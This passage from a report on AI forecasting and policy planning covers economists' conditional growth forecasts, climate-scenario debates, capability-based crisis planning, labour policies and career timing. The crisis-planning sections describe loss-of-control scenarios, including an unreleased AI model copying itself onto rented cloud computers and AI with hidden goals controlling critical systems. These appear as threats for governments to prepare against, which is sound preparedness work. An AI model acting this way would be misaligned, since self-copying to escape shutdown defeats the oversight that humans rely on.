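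Learning that AI progress will be rapid would make the economists less certain about growth. The standard deviation of their combined forecasts for growth in 2030 was 1.5 percentage points. It fell to 1.4 points if they assumed slow or moderate progress, but rose to 2.0 points if they assumed rapid progress. An official who learned that rapid progress was coming should therefore raise her growth forecast and widen the range around it.

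The wide ranges also make it hard for a minister to tell from economic growth which scenario the country is in. Growth of 3% a year would fit comfortably within the economists' expectations for rapid progress, and would not be surprising under moderate progress either.

A single average also hides the outcomes that might do the most damage. For labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist expected 55%, with a range from 45.5% to 61%. When the team combined all the economists' forecasts for that scenario, about one seventh of the probability lay below 45%. Rapid progress itself had a 14% chance, so the chance of both is roughly 2%. A pension system that works at 58% participation might fail at 44%, and testing it only against the average would not reveal this.

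### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues also used the probabilities to study why experts disagree, as distinct from how uncertain they are. Two people may give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or because they expect the same improvement but disagree about how it would affect the economy.

The team illustrates this with two invented forecasters. The overall forecasts in the last column follow from the other figures.

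| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A and B disagree mainly about AI. If B adopted A's view of AI but kept his own view of economics, his overall forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing most of the gap. If he adopted only A's view of economics, his forecast would fall slightly, to 2.6%.

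The real economists were different. The team fitted probability curves to each person's overall forecasts and to their forecasts for rapid progress, and from these worked out what that person must believe about slow and moderate progress combined. It then pooled the curves and divided the total variance into four parts.

| Source of variance among economists | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
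|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the probabilities of the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about the outcome within a scenario is about 50 times as large as disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. Both kinds of disagreement are small compared with each economist's own uncertainty. In the AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, however, disagreement within scenarios made up 62% of the variance, so these experts differed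 from one another by more than their own stated uncertainty.

The result arises partly because the economists expected rapid progress to change growth only a little. Suppose half of a group gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other half gives it 25%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the two halves' overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If it adds 15 points, they differ by 3 points. Among people who expect AI to transform the economy, disagreement about when it will arrive would therefore affect growth forecasts far more than it did in this sample.

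### Cunningham's opposing view

Karger and colleagues present their finding as a challenge to the economist Tom Cunningham, whom they quote as writing, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI capabilities will improve, and less about how quickly AI will spread or how easily its work can replace human services.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of extra annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on a similar range, puts the gap between the extremes at close to a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

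The list partly supports Cunningham's view. Twelve of the 14 estimates are below 3 points. The other two, at 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI learns to do most or all human tasks. Several of the low estimates also share inputs. Researchers at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund adapted Acemoglu's method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes, as he does, that firms can profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks. The low estimates are largely for AI close to today's, so much of the gap between them and the two high estimates comes from different assumptions about what AI can do.

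But the list mixes conditional forecasts with unconditional ones. The 30% comes from GATE, a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI. Cunningham quotes Erdil saying that he does not personally predict such growth in the United States over the next ten years, because he expects it to take longer and is unsure of the model. His model's result and Acemoglu's forecast for the next decade concern different futures, so comparing them does not show what either would predict about the future the other analysed.

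Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three descriptions of AI, so the remaining disagreement was bound to be more about economics, but it could have been small, and it was not. A comparison with GATE also supports their emphasis on economics. GATE projects growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, while the median economist in the survey expected 3.5% in 2050 even if AI could surpass people at most tasks by 2030. The economists are not assuming weaker AI. They may be assuming that employers will give it much less work, but Cunningham counts adoption as an economic question too.

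Both sides can be right about the forecasts they studied. Published estimates differ largely because their writers make different assumptions about AI, but economists who are told to make the same assumptions still disagree about AI's effects.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

Some of the disagreement that the survey attributes to economics may be about AI. Respondents who agreed that progress would be rapid could still have imagined anything from AI that barely meets the description to AI that goes far beyond it. The descriptions also combined office work with robotics, so one person might expect robots everywhere while another expected only excellent software. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

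The problem is probably worse for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Two economists might agree completely about 2030 but expect very different progress over the next 20 years, and the analysis would count this as disagreement about economics. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 12% of the variance in labour force participation for 2030 but 40% for 2050.

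Combining the slow and moderate scenarios causes a similar error. Suppose two economists both expect 2.0% growth under slow progress and 2.8% under moderate progress. If progress isn't rapid, one thinks it has a 70% chance of being slow, and the other thinks 20%. Their forecasts for the combined scenario are then about 2.2% and 2.6%. They disagree only about AI, but the analysis counts the difference as disagreement about the economy. An error of this size would not reverse the result, since the economists' actual forecasts for 2050 typically differed from the average for the same scenario by nearly a percentage point.

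Some respondents also contradicted themselves. For example, a respondent might give rapid progress a 30% chance and say that growth would then be anywhere from 1% to 9%, but also say that overall growth will almost certainly be between 2% and 3%. No belief about the other scenarios can make those answers consistent. According to the paper's text, 11% to 21% of the economists' sets of answers were incoherent in this sense, depending on the question, but a table in its appendix gives about 6% to 16%. The same table gives 22% to 42% for the general public.

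The team excluded these answers from the analysis of disagreement, although some of the people who gave them may have held sensible beliefs that the fitted curves represented badly. The exclusions may also make the choice of scenario look less important than it is, because people who thought rapid progress both likely and very different from the other scenarios had more opportunity to contradict themselves and so be excluded.

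### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

The economists expect 55.0% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. Karger and colleagues multiply the 4.2-point difference by an adult population of about 270 million to get 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million jobs lost because of AI. They add in a footnote that the difference does not isolate the effect of AI, because futures with rapid progress probably differ from those with slow progress in other ways.

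An invented example shows how large such a difference can be even if AI has no effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Growth is 3% without a war and 1% with one, whatever happens in AI. Rapid AI progress has a 20% chance if there is no war, but is impossible if there is one because there would be too few chips.

Someone who knows all this should forecast 3% growth if AI progress is rapid, because rapid progress means there was no war. If progress is not rapid, she should forecast about 2.5%, because a war may be the reason. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and they differ by half a point even though AI contributes nothing to growth. Subsidising AI research would therefore not raise growth, but preventing the war would improve the prospects for both AI and growth.

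Conditional forecasts can also hide harm that AI causes. Respondents could assume that governments would react to rapid progress, for example with retraining or new benefits, and the economists mentioned such reactions in their explanations. A forecast of modest unemployment may therefore mean that AI displaces few people, or that it displaces many and the government helps them. The British scenarios exclude any new British policy on AI, so their unemployment levels are not directly comparable with the survey's.

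Another problem with the figure of 10 million lost jobs is that people leave the labour force when they retire early or go back to university, as well as when they stop looking for work. If AI made shareholders rich enough to retire at 50, labour force participation would fall without anyone losing a job they wanted.

To estimate what AI causes, a forecaster would have to specify what changes AI progress and what stays the same. For example, she might compare two futures with the same laws and international situation, one where a new training method succeeds and one where it fails. Respondents to the survey came closer to this when they estimated the effects of particular policies, because they compared each policy with having none of the proposed policies.

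### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers argued about probabilities for scenarios long before AI researchers did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. The team, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, deliberately gave them no probabilities and called them equally sound. The panel's 2001 assessment used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

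The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that officials need to know how likely the high temperatures are before they can decide how much to spend on avoiding them. If the experts don't tell them, he argued, officials will guess, and they know less than the experts do.

Their guesses could differ a great deal. Someone who treats every temperature in the panel's range as equally likely would put the chance of more than 5 °C of warming at 18%. Someone who assumes that the middle of the range is most likely, and that the probability falls steadily to zero at both ends, would put it at 7%, though the published range supports neither figure.

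Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun the social and economic history of the 21st century. Emissions also depend on choices that people have not yet made. They feared that probabilities from experts would replace an admission of uncertainty with false precision.

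Schneider's argument applies strongly to the British AI scenarios. An official who sees five scenarios without probabilities may well give each a 20% chance. She would then believe there is a 20% chance of AI with hidden goals controlling critical systems, as in Take-Off, and a 40% chance of a future that scores 4 or 5 for labour displacement. Nobody at the Government Office for Science estimated either number, and both would change if the writers split one scenario in two or dropped another to keep the report short.

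Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choices also applies strongly to AI, especially when the reader makes the choice. A forecaster can reasonably estimate the chance that the American government will restrict the training of large AI systems. But a president deciding whether to restrict it cannot treat that estimate as a fact about the world, and needs a forecast of what would happen under each decision. A student or a small firm has almost no influence on AI progress, so it can use an overall probability without this difficulty.

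Their point about repeated measurement is weaker. Forecasters regularly put probabilities on events that happen only once, such as elections, and others can check their accuracy across many forecasts. But that record consists mostly of questions that resolve within a few years, so it is less useful for judging forecasts of growth in 2050.

When a scenario has no probability, readers may give it a misleading label. This later happened with RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions that climate researchers used in thousands of studies and many called "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to the label in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020). In RCP8.5, coal use rises about fivefold by the end of the century, which they considered increasingly implausible as clean energy became cheaper. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3 °C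 of warming, while RCP8.5 implied nearly 5 °C. They wanted researchers to say how likely such pathways were, and warned that exaggerating the danger could make people feel that action was hopeless.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions* (2020), arguing that it had matched total emissions closely since 2005 and remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Even an unlikely worst case can also be worth studying because of the harm it would cause.

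The labels of AI scenarios can mislead in the same way. Readers who took the title of *AI 2027* as the expected date of AGI made much the same mistake as those who took RCP8.5 for business as usual. If a ministry planned only for Take-Off, it might neglect the ordinary training and benefits that people would need under slower progress. But dropping Take-Off because it seemed improbable would also be a mistake. If losing control of AI would do 100 times as much harm as a recession, a 2% chance of it has the same expected harm as two certain recessions.

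Rough probabilities for broad levels of AI capability are therefore worth publishing, as long as forecasters explain their reasons and show how much they disagree. Detailed stories such as Open Frontier are better published without probabilities, but with a warning that they are not equally likely.

It also helps to publish the probabilities separately from the conditional forecasts, because they can go out of date at different speeds. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its own expert panel a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but expected 3.0% growth in 2030 if it happened, compared with 3.3%. Different economists answered the two surveys, so Karger and colleagues cannot tell how much opinion had changed. A reader who believes opinion did change can raise the probability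 of rapid progress and keep the growth forecasts as they are.

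## How do governments and organisations turn scenarios into plans?

No government can prepare fully for every AI scenario, so each has to decide which preparations come first. One approach is to rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Another is to look for measures that would work acceptably in many futures, without first agreeing on how likely each future is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first approach suits AI badly, and tries out a version of the second on crises that advanced AI might cause.

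### When planners prepare for one danger

An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the next pandemic was COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues, drawing on the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, write that British preparations had not accounted for such spread and that the response was ineffective as a result.

The ranking was roughly right, since a pandemic did come, but the preparations failed because they depended on the details of one disease. Telling people to stay at home when they feel ill does little against a virus that spreads without symptoms. The capacity to test huge numbers of people would have helped against either disease. An AI plan can be just as narrow. If officials plan to stop a dangerous AI by phoning the company that runs it, the plan fails once the AI has copied itself onto computers rented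 from someone else.

Likelihood rankings can also exclude AI risks before anyone plans for them. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it rates less likely than once in 100,000 years. In 2026, the two-year limit would exclude a crisis expected in 2030.

### The choice depends on the rule

Suppose a labour ministry is considering a retraining scheme. The table gives invented costs to society in billions of dollars, including the cost of the scheme.

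| Option | If few people lose their jobs | If many people lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 20 |
| Small scheme | 0.5 | 16 |
| Large scheme | 3 | 10 |

If there is a 20% chance that many people lose their jobs, the small scheme has the lowest expected cost, at $3.6 billion. If the chance is 40%, the large scheme has the lowest expected cost, at $5.8 billion. Two advisers who agree on every figure in the table would therefore recommend different schemes if one put the chance at 20% and the other at 40%.

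Some rules avoid this dispute because they don't use probabilities. A ministry that wants insurance against the worst case compares each option's worst outcome and picks the large scheme, which never costs more than $10 billion. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best choice in every scenario and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Having no scheme could cost up to $10 billion more than the best choice, the small scheme up to $6 billion more, and the large scheme up to $3 billion more, so this rule also picks the large scheme.

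Both rules would still give the same advice even if the chance of mass job losses were one in a million. Their advice can also depend on which scenarios the ministry includes. Suppose it adds a scenario in which AI takes over so many kinds of work that retraining is useless. The worst outcome is then $20 billion without a scheme and $23 billion with the large one, so the worst-case rule favours doing nothing, while minimax regret still favours the large scheme.

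Sarma and colleagues at RAND describe a similar dispute about preparing for early AGI. People who favour heavy preparation argue that being unprepared could be disastrous, and that experts and monitoring systems would be useful even if AGI came late. Their opponents point to less visible harms, such as rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or research that nobody starts. They also object that anyone who mentions a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. The RAND team would look first for measures valuable in many scenarios.

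### Stress tests and robust plans

A robust option does acceptably well in many scenarios, though it may not be the best in any of them. A no-regret option is worth having in every scenario. Few large programmes qualify as no-regret, because almost anything expensive looks wasteful in at least one scenario. Deciding in advance which department would lead the response to an AI crisis probably qualifies, because it costs very little.

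Sarma and colleagues list several robust investments for governments: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it worked quite differently from today's systems. The list doesn't include how much to invest in each. Hiring 20 AI specialists may make sense in every scenario, but hiring 2,000 makes sense only in some.

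In a stress test, planners assume that a scenario has happened and work out where their plan would fail. The British Government Office for Science wants departments to do this with its five scenarios for 2030. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the Office advises departments to check whether a plan still works in each scenario and to note which changes they would need in several scenarios.

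In Slow Burn, the ministry's large retraining scheme might have trouble filling its places. In Transformation Economy, tax revenue falls as unemployment rises, so the scheme could lose its funding when the most people need it. Some courses might also prepare people for office work that AI is about to take over. The ministry could respond by building up a reserve and choosing the courses later.

The Office also recommends backcasting, in which a team picks a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This can show that some steps must start soon, for example that a law must pass in 2027 to take effect by 2030. But it doesn't test what happens to the plan if that future never arrives, so it can't replace a stress test.

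Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which turns stress testing into a repeated process. Analysts test a plan against many futures, often with a computer model, and look for what the failures have in common. They change the plan and test it again. In the retraining example, they might find that the scheme fails mainly when 5% of workers lose their jobs before the first courses open. Officials can then discuss how plausible that condition is and how to open courses sooner, which is easier than agreeing on probabilities for whole scenarios.

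The process often leads to a new option. Suppose the ministry starts with a few courses but passes the necessary laws and signs contracts that let it expand quickly. This costs $1 billion if few people lose their jobs and $12 billion if many do. Its expected cost is $3.2 billion if the chance of mass job losses is 20% and $5.4 billion if it is 40%. At either probability, this is lower than the expected cost of any option in the table, so the two advisers can agree on a plan without agreeing on the probability.

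The $12 billion figure depends on the ministry noticing the job losses in time to expand the scheme. If it notices late and mass job losses cost $18 billion instead, the expected cost rises to $4.4 billion or $7.8 billion, and the small scheme would have been cheaper in both cases.

### Rating what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to emergencies. They think governments will find it easier to work out what they would need to do in a crisis than to estimate how likely it is. In their example, an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can establish who would detect this today, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

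The team chose four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each threat, they chose three uncertainties, each with two possible values. For cyberattacks, the uncertainties are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts by itself or needs a person's approval. This gives eight combinations for each threat, and the team looked for a published scenario to match each one. Where several matched, they took the most severe.

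Four threats with eight scenarios each should give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives a total of 28 in one place and 29 in another.

A capability in this method is an action applied to a target, such as "cut off" applied to "AI systems in use". The team listed 65 of them and designed a procedure for rating each one in every scenario. It begins with three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

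- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?

Raters then score effectiveness as negligible, partial or major, and side effects as low, significant or severe. Separate scores matter because some measures are both very effective and very harmful, such as a government shutting down the internet to stop an AI from spreading.

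Suppose raters assess shutting down rented data centres as a response to the scenario in which a model copies itself. They judge this applicable and necessary, but not deployable, because no agency has the legal power to do it. They rate its effectiveness as major and its side effects as significant, since hospitals and banks use the same data centres. The table shows how this invented rating fares under the five decision rules the team compared.

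| Rule | What a capability must satisfy | Data-centre shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, side effects not severe | Passes |
| Decisive-only | Major effectiveness, side effects not severe | Passes |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, low side effects | Fails |
| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective | Passes |
| Worst-case | As load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence | Depends on the scenario |

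A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. The name "no-regret" therefore overstates the result, because a capability can lead that ranking without helping in every scenario, and it may have significant side effects where it does help. The team also calls the load-bearing rule "minimax", but it is different from minimax regret.

### How much can 13 capabilities show?

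The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. The same small group chose the scenarios and listed the capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative, so the pilot is best read as a demonstration of the method.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this held in a full study, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be. However, the rules were likely to agree because four of the five require partial effectiveness and differ only in what else they require. The decisive-only rule, which requires major effectiveness, gave a different ranking. Mobilising institutions met it in one scenario (4%), while cutting off AI systems in use met it in nine (32%), the highest score. Because there were only 28 scenarios,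 changing a few ratings could alter the order.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, and the team concludes that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of being ready, independently of the others, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time. The conclusion relies heavily on the raters' view that nothing could replace a missing capability. In a real crisis people improvise, and a partial response might still save many lives.

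The raters thought governments would find it hardest to improvise in loss-of-control and power-concentration scenarios. Several existing institutions could help with biological attacks and cyberattacks. This seems plausible, since countries already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres but have never had to recover control of an AI.

None of the 13 rated capabilities was indispensable for "Winning the AGI Race", a power-concentration scenario. An indispensable capability may be among the 52 that nobody rated, or emergency response may be the wrong tool for a gradual shift in power.

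The method gives no scenario a probability, but it implicitly gives more weight to dangers that appear in more scenarios. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government adopted in the mid-2000s for planning its emergency capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism. Suppose one capability helps in all 12 of these and no others, while another helps in half of them and in all three of the others. The first helps in 80% of scenarios and the second in only 60%. If the terrorism scenarios as a group counted as much as the other three together, the first would score 50% and the second 75%, reversing their order.

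Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and try to limit it by stating their uncertainties in advance and covering every combination of them. But they still chose the four threats, and they preferred severe scenarios. As a first check, they compared their scenarios with the five British ones. Each scenario fits at least two of these, but as a group they fit Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, so a ministry that expects slow progress would want a different set.

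The ratings also leave out how much each capability costs and when to pay for it, which a finance minister would ask about. For now, the team recommends naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts the government has with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps are cheap enough to be worth taking even if the pilot's rankings turn out to be wrong.

### Which policies suit which scenario?

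Karger and colleagues asked the economists in their survey how six policies would affect the American economy by 2030. The economists estimated each effect twice, once for the future they expected and once assuming rapid AI progress. The table gives the median estimated effects, in percentage points, compared with having none of the six policies.

| Policy | Annual growth (expected / rapid) | Labour force participation (expected / rapid) | Economists in favour |
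|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1.0 | 72% |
| Higher unemployment benefits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62% |
| Large federal AI programme | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 56% |
| Basic income | 0 / 0 | −2.0 / −2.0 | 37% |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 31% |
| Job guarantee | 0 / 0 | Between +1 and +2 | 14% |

Retraining support would pay displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for courses. The basic income would give every adult citizen $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services. The job guarantee would offer any adult a federally funded job at $15 an hour or more.

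Retraining comes closest to a robust option, because the economists expect it to help a little in both cases and more if AI progress is rapid. Without any of the policies, they expect 61% of adults to be in the labour force in 2030, or 60% under rapid progress, so raising participation by one percentage point would roughly offset the difference. Some economists were less confident and wrote that AI might automate jobs faster than people could retrain for new ones.

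The best policy for growth depends on the scenario. The federal AI programme leads in the expected future and ties with retraining under rapid progress. But no policy changes from helpful to harmful between scenarios, so the choice of goal matters more than the choice of scenario. The job guarantee has the largest positive effect on participation and the least support among economists. Most economists favour higher unemployment benefits despite expecting no effect on growth or participation, and some explained that benefits steady people's incomes.

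Labour force participation is also a poor measure of a basic income's effects. A fall of two percentage points means about five million fewer adults in the labour force, but some of them would have left by choice. Karger and colleagues asked economists whether they supported a basic income in general, not under each scenario, so the survey can't show how many would switch to supporting one if AI progress were rapid. Some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable.

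Others have matched policies directly to scenarios, as Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, does in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). According to Karger and colleagues, its ideas range from training grants for mild disruption to sovereign wealth funds and new sources of government revenue for severe disruption. (A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, which could pay citizens a share of AI profits.) AllMind's *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a summary on a market-news site, lists ideas between these two extremes, including special help for workers displaced by AI and taxes on computing power.

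The menu is useful because it links each policy to the conditions under which a government might want it. But a government that waits for a severe scenario before creating a wealth fund may be too late, because a fund needs years to grow and shares in AI companies would probably already be expensive. The government could instead set up a small fund early and decide later whether to expand it, as in the retraining example.

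Anthropic returned to the subject in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026). The framework discusses a future in which AI can generally replace human labour, and argues that sharing the gains would then be a bigger problem than achieving growth. Brookings, an American think tank, describes Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework organised around scenarios. The company has a stake in which policies governments choose, especially taxes on AI, so officials should have its proposals assessed independently.

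Scenarios that leave out government action can't show which of these policies works. In September 2026 Anthropic published an interactive tool for exploring AI's effects on the economy. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the tool leaves out policy responses and calculates output without accounting for whether people can afford to buy it. An official could use it to see how many workers might need help, but not to judge unemployment benefits, because one of their main purposes is to keep people spending after they lose their jobs.

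### Signposts, and the time to act on them

A plan that can expand later needs signposts, which are observable signs, agreed in advance, that events are moving towards a particular scenario. Sarma and colleagues propose two that should make officials reconsider plans that assume slow AI progress. One is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without human help. The other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

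It is hard to tell whether the AI systems of 2026 have passed either of these, because the wording is vague. The first doesn't specify how often the AI must succeed. A single impressive project would satisfy a lenient reading, but a strict reading, which requires AI to succeed most of the time, has probably not been met. Even for eight-hour software tasks, the superforecasters' median date for an 80% success rate was 2028. A ministry would want to check this forecast against recent tests.

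The second signpost depends on what counts as research. Suppose AI writes 80% of a laboratory's code, and coding takes up 40% of its researchers' time. The laboratory could report that AI has automated 80% of its programming or 32% of its research, and only the first figure is over half. Outsiders can't easily check either figure. The RAND team wants AI companies to develop standard ways of measuring this, but notes that competition may discourage any one company from publishing its figures.

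Ministries would need to agree on these details before adopting such a signpost. Otherwise, officials who oppose the planned response can argue that AI hasn't reached the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreements like this can block joint action between countries, as they have in climate negotiations.

Sarma and colleagues also advise against signposts that trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically. A threshold chosen years earlier may turn out to be unimportant, or the right response may depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. A sensible compromise is to commit in advance to making a decision, but not to what the decision will be. For example, a law could require the labour minister to tell parliament, within 60 days of a signpost being reached,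 whether she will expand retraining and why.

Signposts can quickly go out of date. A table of indicators in the RAND review describes AI as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, but elsewhere the review reports that a Google model had scored about 85% by 20 February 2026. The RAND team recommends tracking several indicators continuously, because annual reviews would be too slow if AI developed very powerful abilities in the late 2020s.

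Even an accurate signpost doesn't help if the response takes too long. Suppose employment statistics take six months to show a sharp fall in hiring, parliament needs 18 months to pass a law, and colleges need another year to hire teachers. The first students would start three years after hiring began to fall. If most of the job losses happen within two years, the ministry has to act on an earlier sign, such as what AI can do or how many firms are buying it. Earlier signs produce more false alarms, so they suit cheap steps, such as drafting the law, better than expensive ones.

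Sarma and colleagues would let governments delay economic policy until the effects are measurable, but only if they build the systems for benefits and retraining years in advance. The researchers concede that this approach assumes disruption will take years to unfold. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If they are right, many of the preparations the RAND team recommends would not be ready in time. The team concludes that governments should start now and prioritise measures they can complete quickly. For example, a list of emergency contacts might take a month, while a new agency could take several years.

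### What institutions have done with AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to be a shared starting point for planning across the British government. Among other things, it advises departments to work out what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching. A July 2026 article in Global Government Forum describes this intended use but gives no example of a department changing a decision because of the scenarios. The article appeared shortly after the scenarios, so it could hardly have reported one.

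Britain also has an established process that could use AI scenarios. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time had people deliberately look for weaknesses in the assessment. Mengesha and colleagues suggest using AI scenarios in this process, though they found that no organisation was responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs across its departments.

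Among firms, AI developers have gone furthest in attaching actions to signposts. Several have made voluntary "if-then commitments" to add security or safety measures once their AI reaches a defined level of dangerous ability. They don't have to predict when that will happen. However, the thresholds differ between companies, and outsiders can't reliably confirm when a company has reached one.

A company can also change its commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy so that it would slow its AI development only if rivals took measures that others could verify. This is understandable for a firm that fears losing its position to less careful competitors, but it means officials can't rely on a company's published threshold in their own plans, since AI could reach the threshold without the company slowing down.

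Scenarios are also used in tabletop exercises, such as the wargames behind *AI 2027*, although those wargames shaped a scenario rather than a government's plans. An organisation could check whether an exercise changed its plans by recording its budget and priorities beforehand and comparing them with what it adopted afterwards. It would also need to record other reasons for any change, because a department that hires AI specialists after an exercise may have already intended to hire them.

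## How can one person use AI scenarios to choose a career?

To choose a career using AI scenarios, a student has to work out how each one would affect the jobs open to her, and how much she would lose by preparing for the wrong scenario. She can usually take only one degree at a time, and she pays for it before she knows which scenario is coming, whereas a ministry can start a small retraining scheme and expand it later.

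Career advice about AI serves two aims. Some people want to influence how AI develops, for example by working on safety or policy, so their work has to have an effect before AI transforms the world. Others want a secure living, so they need an income that will last through the change. A two-year contract at an AI policy institute might suit the first aim but be a poor choice for the second.

### Which date should a person plan for?

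Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) about his new book, he describes three scenarios for when AI will outperform people at most tasks, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He thinks people should plan for different dates, because they have different amounts of influence at different stages of their careers. A senior government official can affect AI policy now and may have retired by 2040, so she has good reason to act as if AGI is close. A new graduate has little influence today and could have much more in ten years, so he might do better to plan for a later date.

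This reasoning assumes that influence takes years to build, but Todd also says that people with no background in AI can move into policy, communications or operations jobs in the field within a couple of months. If so, a graduate could also be useful in the early scenario and has less reason to wait. The graduate should check this claim with employers, though, because Todd's organisation encourages people to make such moves.

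Some people who work on AI policy think that nearly everyone with this aim should plan around the next one to four years, because they expect that AI may be able to do AI research by itself within that time. Todd reports that forecasters he considers well calibrated put the chance of this beginning in 2026 at about 10%, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60%. After that, AI might do the work that a newcomer is training for, and governments and companies might already have made the most important decisions. A six-year doctorate would then finish too late. Someone who takes a job now could already be working in the field when officials suddenly want advice, as they did from disease experts in March 2020.

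But even if AGI will probably arrive soon, a person may be able to achieve much more if it arrives later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some strategies take a long time to produce results. Outreach to students, for instance, seems far less valuable if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. A plan that would accomplish ten times as much in the late scenario can be the better choice even if that scenario has only a 20% chance.

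In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates rather than choose between short and long timelines, because experts disagree so much and are individually so unsure. He cites the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, who is known for expecting AGI soon. It implies a 28% chance that AGI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later years. On that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

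Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He would also avoid plans that depend on today's AI companies, technology or politicians, which could all be different by 2035.

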